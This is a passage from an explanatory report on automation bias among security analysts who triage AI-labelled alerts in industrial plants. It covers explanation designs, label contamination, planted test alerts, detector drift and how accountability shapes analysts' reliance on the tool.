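| Raw confidence | Escalate at 70% or more | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
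| Calibrated score with a cost-based recommendation | Escalate at 9.1% or more | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

Compared with the label alone, the third rule cut the total cost by a factor of about six for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest, so the abstract's "orders of magnitude" overstates the reduction. The result mostly reflects the lower threshold, since a rule that escalates more alerts will miss fewer attacks. It illustrates how much the threshold matters, but it can't show that analysts would adopt the threshold if a screen recommended it.

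Chowdhury and Tanvir also assumed, without testing it, that analysts shown raw confidence scores wait for 70% before acting. Even under that assumption, the random forest missed only 109 more attacks than with the label alone, and its total cost fell slightly. An extra safety rule escalated alerts when the model was very uncertain, with a score between 45% and 55%. Those scores were already above the 9.1% threshold, so the rule can't have changed any decision.

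The test data contained at least 32,490 attacks, far more than a real plant would face. With so many attacks, escalating everything might have done fairly well, but the paper does not include that comparison. Chowdhury and Tanvir outline a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leave it to future work.

### Easier to check, or just more convincing?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that explanations often fail to help because people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from it. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, they have no more reason to check than before. On this account, over-reliance should fall when an explanation makes checking much easier.

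The explanation "Matches maintenance pattern" saves the analyst no work, because she would still have to find out which pattern it means and whether tonight's activity fits it. A link to the work order would save her several minutes. Showing her the old and new pump programs with the changed line highlighted would save even more time, but only if she can read ladder logic.

The opposing view is that explanations work largely by persuasion. In Bono's phishing trial and the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the wrong advice that misled participants came with explanations. However, neither experiment had a group that saw the advice without an explanation, so the advice alone may have misled them.

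Malamas and Koutras report more direct signs of persuasion from their simulated SOC. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was definite than when it was hedged, and some cited the system's tone as a reason. A run of high-confidence recommendations also led people to accept the tool's output sooner. But every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, so the confident wording may have appeared on alerts that were easier to accept anyway.

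In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment outside security, showing people the AI's confidence significantly improved how well they matched their reliance to the AI's correctness, but neither written nor visual explanations did.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four kinds of explanation on security alerts. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind. (The results table has no column headings, so the order below is inferred from the text.)

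| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display that opens into a rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

People read the written rationales quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, and novices tended to over-trust them. Counterfactuals took longer and felt more demanding, but people made fewer mistakes with them than with a rationale or a confidence display alone. This fits the idea that explanations help when they give people something to test.

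But the study has a serious gap because it doesn't separate alerts the AI got right from those it got wrong. With the better displays, more people may simply have accepted correct advice. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, so a high score could mean more trust without better judgement. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and calls the design advice preliminary because the sample was small.

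Confidence came last in this study but helped in *Engaging with AI*. Both results could be right, since Rajhans had no group without explanations, and a confidence display may still be better than no explanation. Rajhans also suggests that the display show the model's known gaps, such as a type of device missing from its training data. This seems especially useful for a plant, because an analyst can act on that information without knowing whether the 94% is calibrated.

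Evidence from working SOCs mostly shows whether analysts use the AI's output. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, university analysts overwhelmingly copied the AI's results into their closing reports when it presented them in an easily verified form. The analysts may have confirmed that the results were right, or the form may have reassured them enough to skip the check. Adoption rates can't distinguish between the two.

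Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) seem aware of the danger, ranking over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than hallucinations (fluent but false statements). The study proposes an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure while researchers vary the reasoning, cited sources and confidence shown. Such an experiment could directly test much of this dispute if some of the advice were deliberately wrong.

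### Evidence without a recommendation

*ContextBuddy*, an assistant for intrusion alerts, selects the data most relevant to each alert, such as packet counts. It shows evidence for and against each class of event but doesn't recommend an answer. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each participant classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

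| | All data | Only the data ContextBuddy selected | Free to switch between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

Each condition had only 52 answers, so the improvement from 65.4% to 86.5% is 11 more correct answers. Seven of the 11 were for harmless events that the underlying model had mistaken for attacks. Nobody classified these correctly with all the data, but seven of the 13 people did with ContextBuddy's selection. This suggests that people can sometimes correct a model when they see its evidence without its conclusion.

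But participants seem to have seen explanations in the first condition too, so the gain may have come from less data on the screen. Nobody received a recommendation, so the study can't show whether withholding one reduces automation bias. The condition with free switching always came last, when participants may have been tired. Some also found it confusing when the full data and the selection suggested different conclusions.

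Choosing which evidence to show the analyst can itself introduce bias. If the software leaves out the maintenance calendar at 02:10, the analyst may never wonder whether the visit listed there involved this pump. Singh and colleagues trained their assistant on simulated analysts and plan to test it with professionals.

### Does the explanation name the component that was attacked?

Researchers can test explanations of ICS detectors quite strictly, because in a staged attack they know which sensor or device they manipulated. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested explanations this way on 156 manipulations of two water test facilities and a simulated chemical process. The simplest explanation ranks components by how far their readings differ from the detector's predictions.

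An earlier study reported that this kind of ranking succeeded on eight of 10 attacks. In the larger test, the attacked component ranked first in only 24% to 39% of the cases that the three neural detectors caught, and in 8% and 18% for two statistical detectors. Even the best detector ranked it outside the top 10 in 28% of cases. On average, the neural detectors placed it within the top 14% to 19% of components. At the sodium facility in Blakely's study, which has 143 data channels, that would be about 20th to 27th place.

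Timing is one reason for the errors. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor shut down part of a water-treatment process, but the detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later. By then other readings had changed in response, and the original cause was hard to pick out. An explanation computed too early can also be wrong, because most of the data it uses are still normal. More sophisticated methods, including SHAP, did worse than the simple ranking at the moment of the alarm. They improved when Fung and colleagues used data from just after the attack began, but operators don't know in advance when that will be. An engineer could look for the start of the attack afterwards in the historian's records, so these methods are more promising for investigations than for decisions made during an alarm.

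The methods also had particular trouble with devices that are either on or off, such as some valves and pumps. Combining several methods gave better results than any single one.

More recent methods still fail to identify the manipulated components in many attacks. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for 36 attacks on one of the same water facilities. For 14 of them, the method's top three components included none that the attacker had manipulated.

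An explanation that identifies the wrong component can still help an operator if that component is close to the one attacked. When attackers manipulated an inlet valve, the method in *ShaTS* (2025) ranked the level sensor of the tank fed by that valve first. An operator would probably find the valve from there. For an attack on a pump, the method identified the right pump and gave it 82% of the attribution, compared with 12% from ordinary SHAP. For an attack on another valve, SHAP identified the wrong stage of the plant, which could send a maintenance team to the wrong equipment.

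Published success rates depend on whether near misses count. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) accepts either the source of the attack or a directly affected component as a correct detection, so the level sensor would count. It separately checks whether the links it finds match the plant's known dependencies. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) uses such dependencies to trace a tank overflow caused by a falsified level sensor, but its map of the plant can show that two components are connected without showing which one affected the other.

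Press coverage can make the field sound more advanced than it is. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes a system from the University of Bristol that adds explanations to two detectors, which together caught 40 of 41 attacks. Experts quoted in the article expect the explanations to help operators, but it gives only detection results, and a detector can catch an attack while attributing it to the wrong valve.

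Fung and colleagues also asked seven ICS practitioners to rate the usefulness of imperfect explanations from 1 to 5. A list of 10 components scored 4.29 if it omitted the attacked component 5% of the time, but 1.57 if it did so 40% of the time. A list of 20 components with error rates close to those of the best combined method scored 3.14, or "moderately useful". The practitioners rated hypothetical lists, so their answers don't show whether they would notice that the attacked component was missing.

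A ranking of sensors would add little to the 02:10 alert at first, because the pump is still behaving normally. The analyst would learn more from seeing which line of the pump's program changed. A ranking could help once the new logic disturbs the process, but if the pump only switches on and off, it is among the hardest devices to identify with these methods.

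## How can feedback loops reveal what the AI and the analyst both missed?

An analyst who closes an alert as benign usually hears nothing more about it, whether she was right or wrong. If the pump that triggered the alert fails weeks later, the maintenance team deals with it. In nearly all of her experience, therefore, closing an alert has had no consequences that she could see.

Not every decision can be marked right or wrong, because the true answer isn't always known. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals looking for rare fake IDs, points out that if it were, there would be no need for a human screener. A feedback loop therefore has to get some true answers from a source other than the analyst's own decisions.

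### How a wrong verdict becomes training data

Suppose an intruder did write the new pump program at 02:10. The mistake could enter the next version of the AI tool as follows:

1. The AI labels the change "benign, 94%".
2. The analyst agrees and closes the alert.
3. The ticket system stores the case as benign, in the same way as a change that an engineer has confirmed.
4. The vendor trains the next model on the stored cases.
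5. A similar change some months later receives "benign, 97%", and the next analyst has even less reason to call the plant.

This is label contamination, in which a model learns from recorded answers that are wrong. It also makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose a vendor collects tickets from many plants, covering 100 real attacks, and the AI labelled 80 of them malicious and 20 benign. If analysts accept 46% of the wrong "benign" verdicts, as in Bono's phishing trial, about nine attacks are recorded as harmless. If analysts also confirm all 80 "malicious" verdicts, the records contain only 91 attacks, and the AI's detection rate appears to be 88% instead of 80%. The nine mislabelled cases are also the kind of attack most useful for training the model, because it missed them.

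In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe a triage tool designed to learn this way. It uses a large language model to close harmless alerts in a company's SOC, and it repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to match the analysts' past decisions to dismiss or escalate. Before a new version goes into use, it must escalate every alert in a sample of 100 that the analysts escalated. The tool met this condition for all four types of alert tested. On later alerts it still did so for three types, but for suspicious programs running on computers it escalated only about 81% of the alerts that analysts had escalated.

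These figures measure agreement with the analysts. If the analysts had closed an alert about a real attack, the tool would be marked correct for closing it too, and a version that escalated it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect the company's own priorities and tolerance for risk. That is reasonable for judging whether a blocked phishing site still deserves attention, but whether an intruder changed a pump's program doesn't depend on company policy.

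In a plant, the safety condition would also almost never test whether the tool recognises an attack. The tool relearns from recent alerts and deliberately discards old ones to avoid being limited by outdated standards. If one alert in 3,800 is real, a sample of 100 alerts has less than a 3% chance of containing an attack. The condition would still have some effect, because analysts would escalate some harmless alerts.

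Filtering makes the problem worse because it removes alerts before analysts can disagree with the AI's decision. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed alerts from two-day test runs that included attacks. It cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about three. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts for which it had received evidence that included part of an attack. That left between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert in the analysts' queue. The researchers could count these losses because they knew where the attacks were, but a working SOC doesn't have that information.

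### Four ways to look for missed attacks

| Check | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review of closed alerts | Closures that the evidence didn't justify | Very rare attacks, and attacks that raised no alert |
| Working back from incidents found by other means | Missed attacks that eventually became visible, with or without an alert | Attacks that are still hidden or that everyone took for a fault |
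| Exercises with simulated attacks | Failures at any point between the detector and the control room | Attacks unlike the simulated one, and everyday habits if staff know the date |
| Planted test alerts | How often analysts accept a verdict known to be wrong | Failures of the detector, since the test begins with an alert |

In a blind review, someone who hasn't seen the AI's verdict or the analyst's decision judges the alert again. The AI's written summary should be hidden too, because its wording may give the verdict away. The sample should include some alerts that analysts escalated, or the reviewer will know that a colleague has already closed everything on the list. Chen and colleagues check samples of the alerts their tool has closed, and a single missed threat makes it relearn, but they don't describe these checks as blind.

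Random samples are much better at catching careless work than attacks. If the invented plant from earlier reviews a random tenth of its 3,650 alerts a year, it has only a 10% chance of drawing the one real attack, and the reviewer may then repeat the original mistake. The odds may be even lower in a large SOC. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. It makes sense to review every closed alert about new controller logic and only a small random sample of the rest.

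The morning after an alert is a good time to review it, when the reviewer can ask the control engineer and check the work order. The plant can then store the case as "confirmed harmless", "confirmed attack" or "unconfirmed" and keep unconfirmed cases out of the training data. But people confirm the alerts they find interesting, so a model trained only on confirmed cases would see few routine ones. Also confirming a random sample of routine alerts would reduce this bias.

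Investigators can work back from an incident only after someone discovers it, which at Petro Rabigh took until the second shutdown. A plant can also search for changes before anything breaks. An engineer who compared every controller's program with the approved copy each week would find an unauthorised pump program even if the AI, the analyst and the operator had all overlooked it. The plant must protect the approved copies, because an intruder who can replace them can hide the change.

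Exercises test more of the system but need a safe target. A team could load altered logic onto a spare test-bench PLC that the monitoring software treats as part of the plant. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes how airport testers start again with harder tests once officers consistently discover their methods. Repeating the same tests would measure how familiar staff are with them. No published study seems to have used such exercises to measure reliance on AI in an industrial plant.

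### What airports learned from planted threats

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again with the planted threat removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

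The best evidence that these scores reflect real detection performance comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The scores predicted how well screeners did in almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Earlier research was less encouraging, with one study finding a correlation of 0.31 between the scores and covert test results in one dataset and none in another.

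Planted threats can look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. The figure was 8% for threats placed in a bag but 65% for those placed among loose items in a tray, where a terrorist is unlikely to leave a gun. The researchers conclude that scores on planted threats probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. A planted security alert could have similar flaws, such as an engineer's account that doesn't exist or a pump program that appears in the alert but not in the engineering log. Analysts who learn to spot these flaws will do well on the test without getting better at finding attacks.

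Buser and colleagues studied an airport whose machines had no automatic explosive detection, so their results don't show whether screeners rely too much on a machine's judgement. Maguire and Dunn evaluated planted images for the US Federal Aviation Administration in a setting closer to a SOC's, where screeners had to decide which of an automatic detector's alarms came from harmless bags. A SOC would also need to plant attacks that carry a wrong "benign" verdict, the kind that misled Bono's analysts.

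It is less certain that planted tests improve people's performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having a second person read the images. Feedback can do harm when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people missed more targets when they were told after each image whether they were right, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. In other experiments, a short session with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing to report a target, and the effect lasted into longer sessions with rare targets and no feedback.

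These results come mostly from visual searches, so they may not hold for alerts. But they suggest that a SOC shouldn't send analysts a "correct" message for every harmless alert they close. It could report misses promptly and offer a short practice session with many attacks at the start of a shift.

### How many planted alerts are enough?

An analyst who catches all 20 planted alerts may still miss a fair number of attacks. If m is her true miss rate, the chance that she catches all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

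(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

If she misses one of the 20, the limit rises to about 22%. She must catch all of 59 planted alerts to show that her miss rate is below 5%, and all of 299 to show that it is below 1%. The limit applies only to attacks that resemble the planted ones.

At the airport, planted threats appeared in 2.9% of the images. If planted alerts made up the same share at an industrial site with 10 ordinary alerts a day, there would be about 109 a year, or 22 for each of five analysts.

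That is too few to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for the person. Reliability changes with the number of tests according to the Spearman–Brown formula,

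new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the old reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old one. With 20 images the reliability would be only about 0.32, and reaching 0.9 would take almost 390. The exact figures would differ in a SOC, but a manager who ranked five analysts on 20 test alerts each would probably be ranking mostly luck. The results for the whole team are more useful. If it caught all 109, its average miss rate would probably be below 3%.

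Planted alerts also create a new risk. They would outnumber real attacks by about 100 to one, so an analyst who recognises an attack could reasonably assume it is a test. She must treat every apparent attack as real until the software tells her it is a test, which it must do before she isolates any equipment or wakes an engineer. The vendor should keep test alerts out of the training data, or the next model may learn to recognise tests.

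### When normal operation changes

A detector can also become inaccurate when the process changes after training. This is called drift, and its causes include new equipment, different settings and worn parts. In recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research, one chemical sensor read between 251 and 272 during the training period but between 168 and 267 later. A backup pump that had always been off also started to run. A detector trained on the first period could flag both changes as suspicious.

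*DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) offered an early way for plant staff to correct this. Its detector predicts sensor readings with a neural network and keeps a list of every combination of pump and valve states seen in normal operation. When it raises an alarm, a technician who knows the process can mark it as false. DAICS then adds the new combination to its list or retrains the part of the network that caused the alarm, which took less than a second.

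With this feedback, false alarms fell from 1,251 to 645 on SWaT and from 684 to 226 on WADI, a test network for water distribution. The technician still had to step in 6.6 times an hour on SWaT, or about 158 times a day, slightly above the benchmark limit of 150 process alarms for one operator. Reporting only alarms that lasted at least five seconds cut this to about two an hour without losing any of the 33 attacks DAICS had detected. A 20-second minimum cut it to about one an hour, but left five of those attacks unreported.

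Abdelaty and colleagues assume that the technician can recognise a false alarm, and did not test what happens when he is wrong. His mistake can silence later alarms, unlike a wrongly closed ticket, which affects only one alert. Suppose an intruder starts the backup pump, and the technician thinks it has taken over from a broken one. By marking the alarm as false, he adds the intruder's combination of pump and valve states to the list of normal ones, so it will not trigger this check again. If the sensor alarm sounded too, his answer also trains the network to expect the readings the attack produced.

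A plant could treat such a mark as provisional until a control engineer confirms it the next day. It should keep the previous model so it can undo an update, and replay recorded attacks after each update to check that the detector still catches them. At several marks an hour, the engineer couldn't investigate each one separately, so the plant would have to group similar alarms or reduce their number first.

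### Should the detector relearn at all?

A detector that raises false alarms doesn't always need a new record of normal behaviour. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a workflow for finding out what has gone wrong. The workflow checks whether the existing record still describes the plant, whether attacks stand out from normal operation, and whether the scoring and alarm rules make good use of the difference.

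The workflow starts from the errors in a detector's predictions and combines them into one score:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ).

Here r is the list of current errors, μ is their average in normal operation, and Σ describes how they normally vary together. An error therefore counts for more in a reading that is normally easy to predict. To screen for drift, the workflow takes the median score for each hour, then takes the median of those hourly values and divides that by the value expected in normal operation. Shi and colleagues keep the old record if the result is below 3 and consider an update if it is above 10.

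They tested this with five detectors on data from three industrial test facilities. Drift could be severe. On SWaT, an alarm threshold that only 1% of normal training data exceeded flagged about 80% of normal moments later on for four of the detectors, but 1.3% for the fifth. Shi and colleagues then compared three policies by AUC, the chance that a random moment during an attack scores higher than a random normal one. (Guessing would give 0.5.)

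| Policy | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 |
| Always update | 0.759 |
| Update only when the screen recommends it | 0.809 |

All eight detector and facility combinations that the screen marked to be left alone got worse when updated. One combination's score fell from 0.887 to about 0.52, little better than guessing. Of the seven marked for updating, four improved. Sometimes a new threshold was enough. One detector on SWaT caught 71% of attack moments with a false-positive rate of 3.3% after getting a new threshold, compared with 40% and 4.7% after its record of normal behaviour was updated.

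A detector that updates automatically can also learn an attack as normal, even if no technician makes a mistake. SWaT's recordings contain an attack lasting about ten hours, and a detector that updated every hour gradually learned part of it as normal. Its AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.771. Pausing the updates while alarms were unusually frequent recovered most of the loss, but this did not work for every detector.

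The workflow is better suited to investigations than to live control, because the screen uses a complete recording. Shi and colleagues report that it did not transfer reliably to short batch processes, where updating helped on only 5 of the 17 recordings for which the workflow recommended it. A plant could check for drift without knowing about any attacks, but to test whether attacks stand out it would need examples, some of which could come from exercises on a test bench.

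### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Two analysts can have opposite habits but the same rate of agreement with the AI, a figure managers may want because the ticket system can easily calculate it. In this invented example, each analyst handles 1,000 alerts, and the AI is correct on 950 of them.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted | 945 | 900 |
| Correct verdicts overridden | 5 | 50 |
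| Wrong verdicts overridden | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 5 | 50 |
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 95% |

Analyst A catches 90% of the AI's errors. Analyst B catches none and overrides the AI only when it is right. Two rates separate them:

accepted-error rate = wrong verdicts accepted / all wrong verdicts

wrong-override rate = correct verdicts overridden / all correct verdicts

The accepted-error rate is 10% for A and 100% for B, and the wrong-override rate is about 0.5% for A and 5% for B. The share of wrong verdicts an analyst overrides is 100% minus the accepted-error rate. The AI's own error rate, 5% here, belongs in a separate column, as do its errors on alerts it filtered out before any analyst saw them.

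A high accepted-error rate doesn't prove automation bias, because the analyst might have made the same mistake alone. In Bono's trial, the control group never saw the AI's verdicts but still gave the same answer on about 65% of emails, compared with about 83% for the group that saw them. The 29-point difference in miss rates between the two groups is therefore a better estimate of a wrong "benign" verdict's influence than the 46% miss rate alone.

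A SOC could measure this difference by planting attacks with a wrong "benign" verdict and randomly hiding the verdict on half of them. With about 36 attacks in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Bono's. A team that plants 109 alerts a year could finish in about eight months, but results from only five analysts would be weak evidence about other teams.

None of these rates can be calculated from closed tickets alone. If the analyst's decision is stored as the correct answer, every AI verdict she accepts counts as correct and the accepted-error rate is always zero. The log therefore needs the AI verdict she saw, any judgement she recorded before seeing it, her final decision and the answer that someone later confirmed independently. Such a log could also be used as evidence of who was responsible for a decision, which may make analysts more careful about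 what they write in it.

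## Does making someone accountable reduce the bias?

Expecting to explain a closed alert to someone gives an analyst a reason to check it, which a delay or a pop-up question doesn't. In experiments, students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. The results for professionals are weaker, and someone who mainly fears blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend.

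### Accountable for what?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) used a flight task like the one described earlier, in which students keep a target centred while an imperfect aid announces other events. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. The benefit depended on what they were accountable for. A student who has to answer for her joystick work has good reason to watch the target, which leaves her less attention for the gauges.

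Something similar could happen in a SOC that judges analysts by how many alerts they close in a night. They would be accountable for speed, and the quickest way to close an alert is to accept the AI's verdict. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn careful scrutiny into routine acceptance.

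Unlike the students, professional pilots did not perform significantly differently when Mosier and colleagues made them accountable in a cockpit experiment. Pilots may already feel accountable on every flight, so the experimenters' instruction may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for students. However, conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so a company can't count on an instruction to create that feeling.

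Accountability may help more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. If the groups were equal, each combination of reliability and accountability had only 13 students. Users of a plant's tool that is right 94% of the time see fewer errors that would remind them to check it.

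Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, notes that in earlier experiments the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure. Wilkins therefore left the authority figure out of a computer game in which 40 people shared resources with an automated partner, a setting closer to that of a night-shift analyst with no manager watching. Half of the participants expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data.

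The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the individual scores of the player and the partner, but not in their combined scores, their workload or how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison was uneven, because people who believe nobody is recording a game have less reason to try. The experiment also measured cooperation, not whether anyone caught a wrong verdict. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, seems to describe the same experiment, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

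Telling people that they are responsible may have no effect. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI, people who learned about the system's errors checked its output more, but people who learned about their own responsibility did not. The paper distinguishes responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability. An analyst whose name is on a ticket is responsible for it, but she is accountable only if someone may ask her about it.

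Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because most of the experiments were short. An analyst might expect questions in her first month but stop expecting them by her sixth if none come.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

People can be held accountable for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability). *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on both and concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to someone whose view they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, wants accuracy, cares about the process and has a legitimate reason to ask.

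Wilkins doubts that these conditions are common at work, where people usually know their audience. But an analyst can know her reviewer well without knowing what he thinks of a particular alert. A SOC manager could preserve some of that uncertainty by not regularly complaining that analysts call the plant too often. Timing also matters, because an analyst who is unexpectedly questioned after closing an alert is more likely to defend her decision than to reconsider it.

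Outcome accountability works poorly in a plant because attacks are rare. An analyst who closes everything unread will probably look less at fault than a careful colleague who makes one reasonable mistake. A manager can judge how analysts reach their decisions much more often than he can judge the outcomes. If analysts handle five high-risk changes a day and a reviewer reads one record in ten, the reviewer sees about 180 decisions a year.

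Process accountability does not always work better than outcome accountability, though. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three studies in which people combined several clues to reach a judgement. Process accountability gave better results on relatively simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not on complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Judging the 02:10 alert seems closer to the complex kind, since a night-time login is ordinary during an annual overhaul but suspicious when nobody has booked any work.

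In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) also review evidence of the benefits but criticise the research for paying too little attention to working relationships. An analyst who trusts her reviewer may admit that she didn't understand the pump's program, but if she distrusts him, she may carry out each required step and write down as little as possible. For example, she could phone the control room, ask only whether everything is all right, and record that she called.

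### When blame decides

Fear of blame can make one analyst escalate everything and another follow the AI. The threshold formula used earlier for the company's costs shows why. An analyst who thinks only of her own position would in effect investigate when the chance of an attack is higher than

B_false / (B_false + B_miss),

where B_false is the cost to her of raising a false alarm and B_miss is the cost to her of missing an attack.

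Suppose escalating an alert takes one click, while she could lose her job for missing an attack, which she considers 10,000 times worse than the click. She will then escalate any alert with more than about a 0.01% chance of being an attack. The average alert in the invented plant has a 0.026% chance, so she escalates even that. The plant then pays for a call about every alert, mostly to protect her from blame.

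Suppose people blame the tool for a missed attack when it labeled the alert "benign", but blame her when she overrides it and wakes an engineer for nothing. If both mistakes are equally bad for her, her threshold for waking an engineer is 50%. So she closes the 02:10 alert, although its 6% chance of being an attack is well above the 2% threshold calculated earlier from the company's costs.

These figures are invented, and most analysts also care about the plant, but research on other workplaces suggests that people consider what their audience wants to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015), reviewing the wider literature, notes that accountability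 has both reduced and amplified cognitive biases.

In some companies, agreeing with the algorithm may be the acceptable answer. If senior managers have just spent a large sum on an AI tool, an analyst may reasonably expect them to question her for ignoring its advice but not for following it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. They examine whether having to report a decision to others changes how much an adviser's accuracy affects people's reliance on it.

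A SOC can reduce this pressure by reviewing agreements with the AI as often as overrides. It can also decide in advance when it is reasonable to wake an engineer, so that an analyst who follows those rules doesn't have to justify the call if the change turns out to be harmless. To discourage her from escalating everything, the reviewer should see how much of the plant engineers' time her escalations take.

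### Who absorbs the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for a failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the command to close it.

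The analyst at 02:10 could end up in the same position. She didn't choose the tool, set its threshold or decide how many alerts one person should handle. She can't read the pump's program, and the verdict on her screen may come from a model that nobody calibrated for her plant. If her name is the only one on the ticket, an investigation could easily end with "analyst failed to verify".

The opposing argument is that without a named person, probably nobody will check. *Check the box!* describes how people feel less responsible for a task when they share it, even with an automated system. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability can erode if computer systems weaken a user's sense of moral agency. An analyst who thinks the tool makes the decision has little reason to telephone the plant.

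These arguments are compatible if each person answers for what they can control. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines how users, technical design and organisations influence automation bias, and all three could contribute to a missed attack at 02:10.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The analyst closed the alert without making a required call | The analyst |
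| She had too many alerts to make the call | The SOC manager, who sets staffing and targets |
| Nobody in the control room answered, or the list of planned work was wrong | The plant manager |
| The vendor knew that the tool misjudged night-time program changes but told nobody | The vendor |
| Nobody tested the tool on the plant's own data before relying on it | The executives who approved its use |

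Several of these can happen on the same night. If an analyst skipped the call because 40 other alerts were waiting, both the analyst and the manager who planned the shift have something to explain.

### What the joint guidance asks for

Guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 divides responsibility in a similar way. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including Australia's cyber security centre, the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It covers AI throughout critical infrastructure, and its worked examples are about predictive maintenance, so applying it to a SOC's alert tool takes some interpretation.

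The agencies warn that people who rely too much on AI can miss safety-related information when the AI misses it. They also warn that an AI's false alarms can add to operators' cognitive load, distract them, lead to further mistakes and stop production unnecessarily. They therefore advise companies to compare the expected number of false positives with the base rate of true positives, as in the earlier example of one true alert in 3,800.

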